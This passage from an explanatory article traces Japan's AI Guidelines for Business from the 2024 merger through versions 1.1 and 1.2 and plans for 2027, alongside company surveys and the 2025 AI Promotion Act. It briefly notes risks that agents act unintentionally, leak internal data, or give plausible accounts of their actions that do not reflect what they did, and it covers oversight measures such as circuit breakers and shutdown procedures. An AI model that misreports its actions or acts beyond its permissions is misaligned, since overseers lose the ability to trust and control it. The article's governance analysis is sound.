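METI had designed the cycle to put the Social Principles into practice, and had left companies to work out their own goals. In the new text, the ministries suggest that a company's goal could be its own policy for following the common guiding principles. The hiring firm, for example, might set a goal for fairness across groups of applicants, measure its tool against that goal and have the results evaluated. By making METI's procedure the means of applying MIC's principles, the merger filled the gap on governance that the Conference's secretariat had noticed in 2022.

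The 2024 text also widened the audience. The employers, whom METI had left out as mere users, should now run a cycle of their own, within their resources and in proportion to the risk. All three roles should also consider the value chain, the series of businesses from the original developer to the final user. The hiring firm might need to agree with its supplier and its customers on who owns the adapted model and who may use applicants' data. When the chain crosses borders, companies should also follow international discussions on data flows. MIC and METI urge managers to treat this work as an investment rather than a cost, though that advice is hard for a small firm to follow.

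### Generative AI and the Hiroshima rules

The newest material deals with generative AI. In slides on its rule-making, MIC listed seven risks identified by the AI Strategy Council as problems that the existing principles could not fully handle. They included leaks of confidential information, disinformation, copyright infringement and job losses. The ministries addressed several of them in the new text. Disinformation has a subheading under human-centricity, where the ministries say businesses should recognise that anyone can now produce false content that looks true, and take the necessary countermeasures. They also say business users should avoid entering confidential information improperly, and they recommend considering education and retraining as the division of work between people and AI changes.

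The 2024 text also changed older principles to account for generative AI. The fairness section now lists prompts, the instructions users type into a system, as a possible source of bias. For example, an employer could introduce bias into a balanced hiring tool by asking it for "young and energetic" candidates. Under the 2024 text, providers should also warn users about in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from the prompt without any change to its stored parameters. This extends the Conference's older concern about systems that change after leaving the developer, because a user can change how a model behaves through a prompt.

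For "advanced AI systems", the ministries added twelve points from the Hiroshima AI Process. These include testing for risks before release, sharing information about incidents, investing in security and, where technically feasible, marking AI-generated content so that people can recognise it. The suggested tests include red teaming, in which a team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Providers and business users of advanced systems should comply with the first eleven points as far as appropriate, and with the twelfth, on promoting responsible use, in full. Developers of such systems should also follow the G7's code of conduct, which goes further, for instance by encouraging them to consider rewarding people who responsibly report weaknesses.

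All of this depends on which systems count as advanced. The ministries' definition, taken from the G7, covers "the most advanced AI systems", including the most advanced foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build) and generative AI systems. It sets no threshold for computing power or capability. If the hiring firm adapted a simple model that scores application forms, it can probably ignore the twelve points. If it adapted a leading language model, it has to work out which of the first eleven are appropriate for a provider. If adapting that model also makes the firm a developer of an advanced system, the code of conduct applies too, including the parts that G7 governments wrote with the largest AI companies in mind.

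## Later versions, the 2025 AI law and the Conference's role since the merger

MIC and METI published the Business Guidelines as a living document and had revised them three times by December 2026. *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026), an article from the little-known Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, takes the revision dates from MIC's page and also reports the plan for the next version.

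| Version | Date | Character |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 April 2024 | The merged text |
| 1.01 | 22 November 2024 | Numbered as a minor update |
| 1.1 | 28 March 2025 | Mostly changes to the appendix, above all on risks |
| 1.2 | 31 March 2026 | AI agents, robots, clearer roles and terms |
| Next | Late March 2027 (planned) | Measures for agents set out role by role, shorter opening |

In practice, the ministries revise the text about once a year, at the end of the Japanese fiscal year. That is frequent for a government document but slow compared with the pace of change in AI. For example, version 1.1 mentioned the efficiency that people expected from AI agents, but the ministries didn't define "AI agent" until a year later.

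For version 1.1, the ministries wanted to leave the basic ideas in the main part largely unchanged and use the appendix to keep up with technology, an MIC official, Yamano, explained at a meeting recorded in MIC's *AIネットワーク社会推進会議（第30回） AIガバナンス検討会（第26回） 合同会議 議事概要* (2025). The appendix sorts AI risks into technical risks, which are mainly specific to AI systems, and social risks, which already existed but which AI can cause or amplify.

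Version 1.1 made few changes to the main part, but some of them matter. In the Japanese text, MIC and METI tell businesses to take care not to include illegal content, such as infringing copies, in training data, and a footnote mentions rights holders' worries about pirated material. Publishers had requested something close to this in 2024 without success, so the ministries at least once kept their promise to consider comments in later revisions. According to Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, version 1.1 also added that it is desirable for businesses to answer reasonable inquiries from rights holders and from people harmed by an AI system's evaluation, which would include a rejected job applicant.

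### Agents and robots in version 1.2

The biggest addition in version 1.2 concerns AI agents and physical AI, two kinds of system that act on their own. In a paper of 12 March 2026, MIC and METI define an AI agent as an AI system that senses its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a particular goal. A program that books a trip is one example. Physical AI, such as a self-driving car, takes in information through sensors, works out for itself how best to reach a set goal, and acts on the real world through motors or other actuators.

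Version 1.2 has only a footnote on "agentic AI", a term that usually refers to several agents working together, and a warning that it may amplify risks. The ministries planned to add a definition and specific risks in a later year, after consulting outside literature.

They name several dangers for agents and physical AI. A system may do something nobody intended, or send internal data to an outside system. It has more inputs and connections for an attacker to exploit, and its complexity may make it harder to control. The suggested precautions differ by role:

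- **Developers** should limit the data a system handles and check that a model is authentic, in case someone has tampered with it. The ministries also warn that when a language model gives grounds for a decision, it is producing plausible reasons and not explaining its internal logic. Auditors therefore cannot rely on an agent's own account of what it did.
- **Providers** should give an agent only the permissions it needs, restrict the tools and systems it can connect to, and build in a way for a person to make the decision. With physical AI, they should also delete data left on the hardware.
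- **Business users** should regularly check the record of what the system has done, and have a person decide where the output could cause serious harm.

The definitions are in the main part, but these precautions are only in the appendix.

### Risks and roles in version 1.2

The ministries moved discriminatory output from the technical risks to the ethical and legal ones but left biased output among the technical risks. They reasoned that deciding whether an output is discriminatory takes legal and ethical judgment and cannot be done from the technology alone.

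This change shows how the annual cycle works. In March 2025, Narihara, a member of the study group under the Conference, said that discrimination depends largely on social context and that discrimination in medical triage, the draft's example of a social risk, was too narrow. The comment came too late for version 1.1, but a year later the ministries replaced the triage example with discriminatory output in general. At the same meeting, Nakagawa, a Conference member, pointed out that the errors of image generators can be creatively useful, and version 1.2 includes a note that "hallucination" may have benefits.

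Narihara also wanted the ministries to separate risks that a company can deal with from those that only society can, such as mass unemployment. They have not done this. *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）のポイント* (Minoda, 2026), a lawyer's commentary on version 1.2, reproduces the table of risks, which still lists job losses next to leaks of confidential information.

In version 1.2, the ministries partly addressed the complaint that they had never said which uses are high-risk. They explained more fully how to set priorities by the size and likelihood of harm, and referred readers to the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. But the list is only a reference, so a company still has to classify its own system.

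The division of labour between developers and providers is clearer than before. Developers are now responsible for post-training, which is further training after a model's initial training. This includes alignment, or adjusting a model to act in line with human intentions and values. Providers are responsible for guardrails, safely designed prompts and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents to help it answer. The ministries deleted a passage that presented retrieval as a remedy for bias, because the documents may be biased too.

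They also made clear, as the 2024 text had not, that a firm is both a developer and a provider if it fine-tunes a model and sells the resulting system, as the hiring firm does. They defined "training" as setting or improving a model's parameters, so in-context learning no longer counts as training.

### Who knows the guidelines and who uses them

MIC has published two surveys of companies. It conducted the first online from 2 to 18 October 2024 and released a summary in February 2025. In the full results, MIC reports 80 responses from 70 firms, but in the summary it gives the number of firms as 80. The second survey ran from 15 October to 7 November 2025 and received 120 responses from 112 firms, according to MIC's summary of 16 February 2026.

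| | Autumn 2024 | Autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry associations surveyed | 3 | 5 |
| Department knows the guidelines | 79% | 81% |
| Shared and used company-wide | 19% | 35% |
| Department has used the guidelines in its work | 40% | 46% |

These figures probably overstate how well Japanese businesses in general know the guidelines. For the first survey, MIC chose three associations that it already had ties with and that had many members working with AI. One of them, the Japan Deep Learning Association, had commented on the 2024 draft. IT and communications companies supplied 61 per cent of the responses. Firms that know the guidelines are also more likely to answer a questionnaire about them. Two respondents said they knew of the guidelines because an employee was a member, presumably of one of the committees that worked on them.

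It is also hard to tell whether use is growing. Even with random samples of this size, a rise from 40 to 46 per cent could easily be due to chance. The rise in company-wide sharing is too large to be chance, but it may reflect a change in who was surveyed. One of the two associations added in 2025 was the AI Governance Association, whose members presumably take more interest in the subject than most. A third survey, which began in October 2026, should be more informative because it covers 32 organisations under the two ministries as well as local governments.

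In 2024, 11 per cent of respondents had used one of the three older guidelines but not the new ones. One company had based its published AI principles on MIC's 2017 and 2019 texts and was still assessing new AI systems under rules derived from them. Of the 32 respondents who had used the new guidelines, 24 had used them to write or update internal rules, but only one had cited them in a contract or similar agreement with another organisation. Only 9 per cent of all respondents had used the checklist or worksheet.

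MIC's February 2025 summary of companies' comments quotes a supplier worried that some customers treated the guidelines as something to follow to the letter and asked their suppliers to comply. This supports the view that voluntary guidance can bind Japanese firms through their customers. Another provider feared the opposite, that many companies would ignore the guidelines and those that followed them would be at a disadvantage.

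The most common complaints were that the text was too long, too abstract and difficult to apply. One respondent had started reading it and given up. In response, METI released a draft user guide for organisations new to AI governance alongside version 1.2, and MIC released a simple rule-based chatbot that finds the relevant passages for a given role or question. For the next version, the ministries plan to shorten the seven-page preface, partly by moving the history of the guidelines to the end of the main part.

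### The draft for 2027

The ministries began discussing the next version with MIC's experts on 30 October 2026. They admitted they had added the advice on agents to existing passages without organising it properly. 日本時事新聞 reports that their new draft list has six categories, including permissions, control of autonomous action and connections with other agents, and gives each role its own tasks. To detect and stop abnormal behaviour, for example, the developer would build in a "circuit breaker", the provider would monitor the whole service, and the user would have a procedure for shutting it down. Robots would have emergency stop buttons and safety devices that work independently of the software.

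These measures would restore the 2017 text's advice on stopping a system, in much more practical detail, although the ministries have not settled the draft's wording. The news site doubts that small firms and local governments could manage all the tasks listed for users, such as reviewing logs and checking permissions. This is a fair concern, since fewer than half of a favourable sample have used the existing text.

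### The AI Promotion Act and the national guideline

Japan had no general law on AI when the ministries wrote version 1.0. The government submitted a bill to parliament on 28 February 2025, promulgated it in June as Act No. 53 of 2025 (the AI Promotion Act), and brought it fully into force in September. The Act created an AI Strategic Headquarters led by the prime minister. According to 日本時事新聞, the current law lets the state investigate and give guidance and advice, but not order a company to do anything.

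Article 13 of the Act provides for a national guideline on the proper development and use of AI, which the Headquarters adopted on 19 December 2025. Under the Cabinet Office's plan, the guideline would set out general ideas, drawing on the Hiroshima AI Process and the OECD principles, and apply to ordinary citizens as well as businesses. Ministries' own guidelines would supply recommended procedures and examples, and everyone was to consult both. The plan lists fifteen such documents, including the Business Guidelines.

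Neither text is binding, though the national guideline has higher standing because an Act of parliament calls for it and a body under the prime minister adopted it. MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), the English translation of version 1.2, describes the national guideline's purpose as encouraging "voluntary and proactive efforts". The ministries still present their own text as Japan's "unified guiding principles" for AI governance, although there is now a more general guideline above it. The national guideline's wider scope partly fills the gap left in 2024, when the merged text stopped addressing consumers.

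The Conference discussed the bill in March 2025, a week after its submission. Hirano, who had also served on the panel whose report led to the bill, called it very rough and said the Business Guidelines would help supply the detail. Another member, Hayashi, asked whether a company that had looked for risks properly would escape liability for one it had failed to notice, and what incentive companies had to cooperate with investigations. Yamano pointed to the Hiroshima reporting framework, under which developers of advanced AI publicly report how they follow the G7 code of conduct. Twenty-five organisations, nine of them Japanese, had done so by March 2026. Yamano did not say whether following the guidelines would protect a company from liability, which remains unclear.

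Since then, the government has started to consider binding rules. On 11 November 2026, a Cabinet Office working group discussed a draft that would require companies with AI above a certain capability level to take safety measures and report to the government. According to 日本時事新聞, an outline released a week later covers systems that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear terrorism, includes foreign companies, and penalizes only failing to report or disobeying an order. IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), citing the news agency Kyodo, reported that the government had settled the outline of an amendment to the Act by 29 November. The amendment would also require companies to report serious incidents.

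The Headquarters and the Cabinet Office have therefore taken the lead on national strategy and legal duties, while MIC and METI still provide the practical advice. That advice still influences other parts of government. For example, the Digital Agency is considering whether to copy the next version's passages on agents into its rules for officials. If the amendment passes, the makers of the most capable systems will have legal duties, but most other companies will still be guided mainly by the Business Guidelines.

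### The Conference as a reviser

In versions 1.1 and 1.2, the ministries name the Conference and METI's study group as the bodies that compile the guidelines, but say they may change this arrangement. The Conference considered the text in March of 2024, 2025 and 2026, and the ministries plan to submit the next version to it in early March 2027.

The 2025 meeting shows how limited the Conference's role has become at that late stage. It lasted 90 minutes. The members were largely satisfied with the draft, and most of their suggestions went into the following year's work. They left any final changes to Sudo and Hirano. METI's group still had to hold its own discussion, and the ministries published version 1.1 three weeks later. Sudo told the members that updating the guidelines would remain central to their work.

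The Conference's AI Governance Study Group does most of the detailed work. Hirano chairs the group, whose 32 members include academics, lawyers, consumer representatives and staff of companies such as Google, Fujitsu and SoftBank. For version 1.2, the MIC side led on new technology and risks, the subjects on which the text was changing fastest. METI's group dealt with the three roles and the definitions of terms, so it decided who counts as a developer, a question the Conference had first tackled in 2017. Both worked on making the text easier to use.

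In August 2026, the ministries moved part of the work on risks to a new nine-member group that answers to both sides. 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026) reports that the group met three times by 26 October to revise ten pages of the appendix. The group's rules make publication the norm, but the ministries withheld the explanatory papers from all three meetings, and the minutes do not record what any member said. The Conference's minutes from March 2025 attribute comments to named members, so outsiders can trace a change such as the one on discrimination. Tracing changes in the 2027 revision of the risks will be much harder for them.

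The MIC office responsible has also changed. A counsellor's office in the ministry's information and communications bureau published the survey results in February 2025, but by February 2026 an AI Policy Promotion Office in the international strategy bureau was responsible for the work. There is no sign that the Conference has issued a guideline of its own since the merger. MIC still publishes separate guidance, including a text on technical measures for AI security and a handbook for local governments, but version 1.2 cites these as the ministry's documents.
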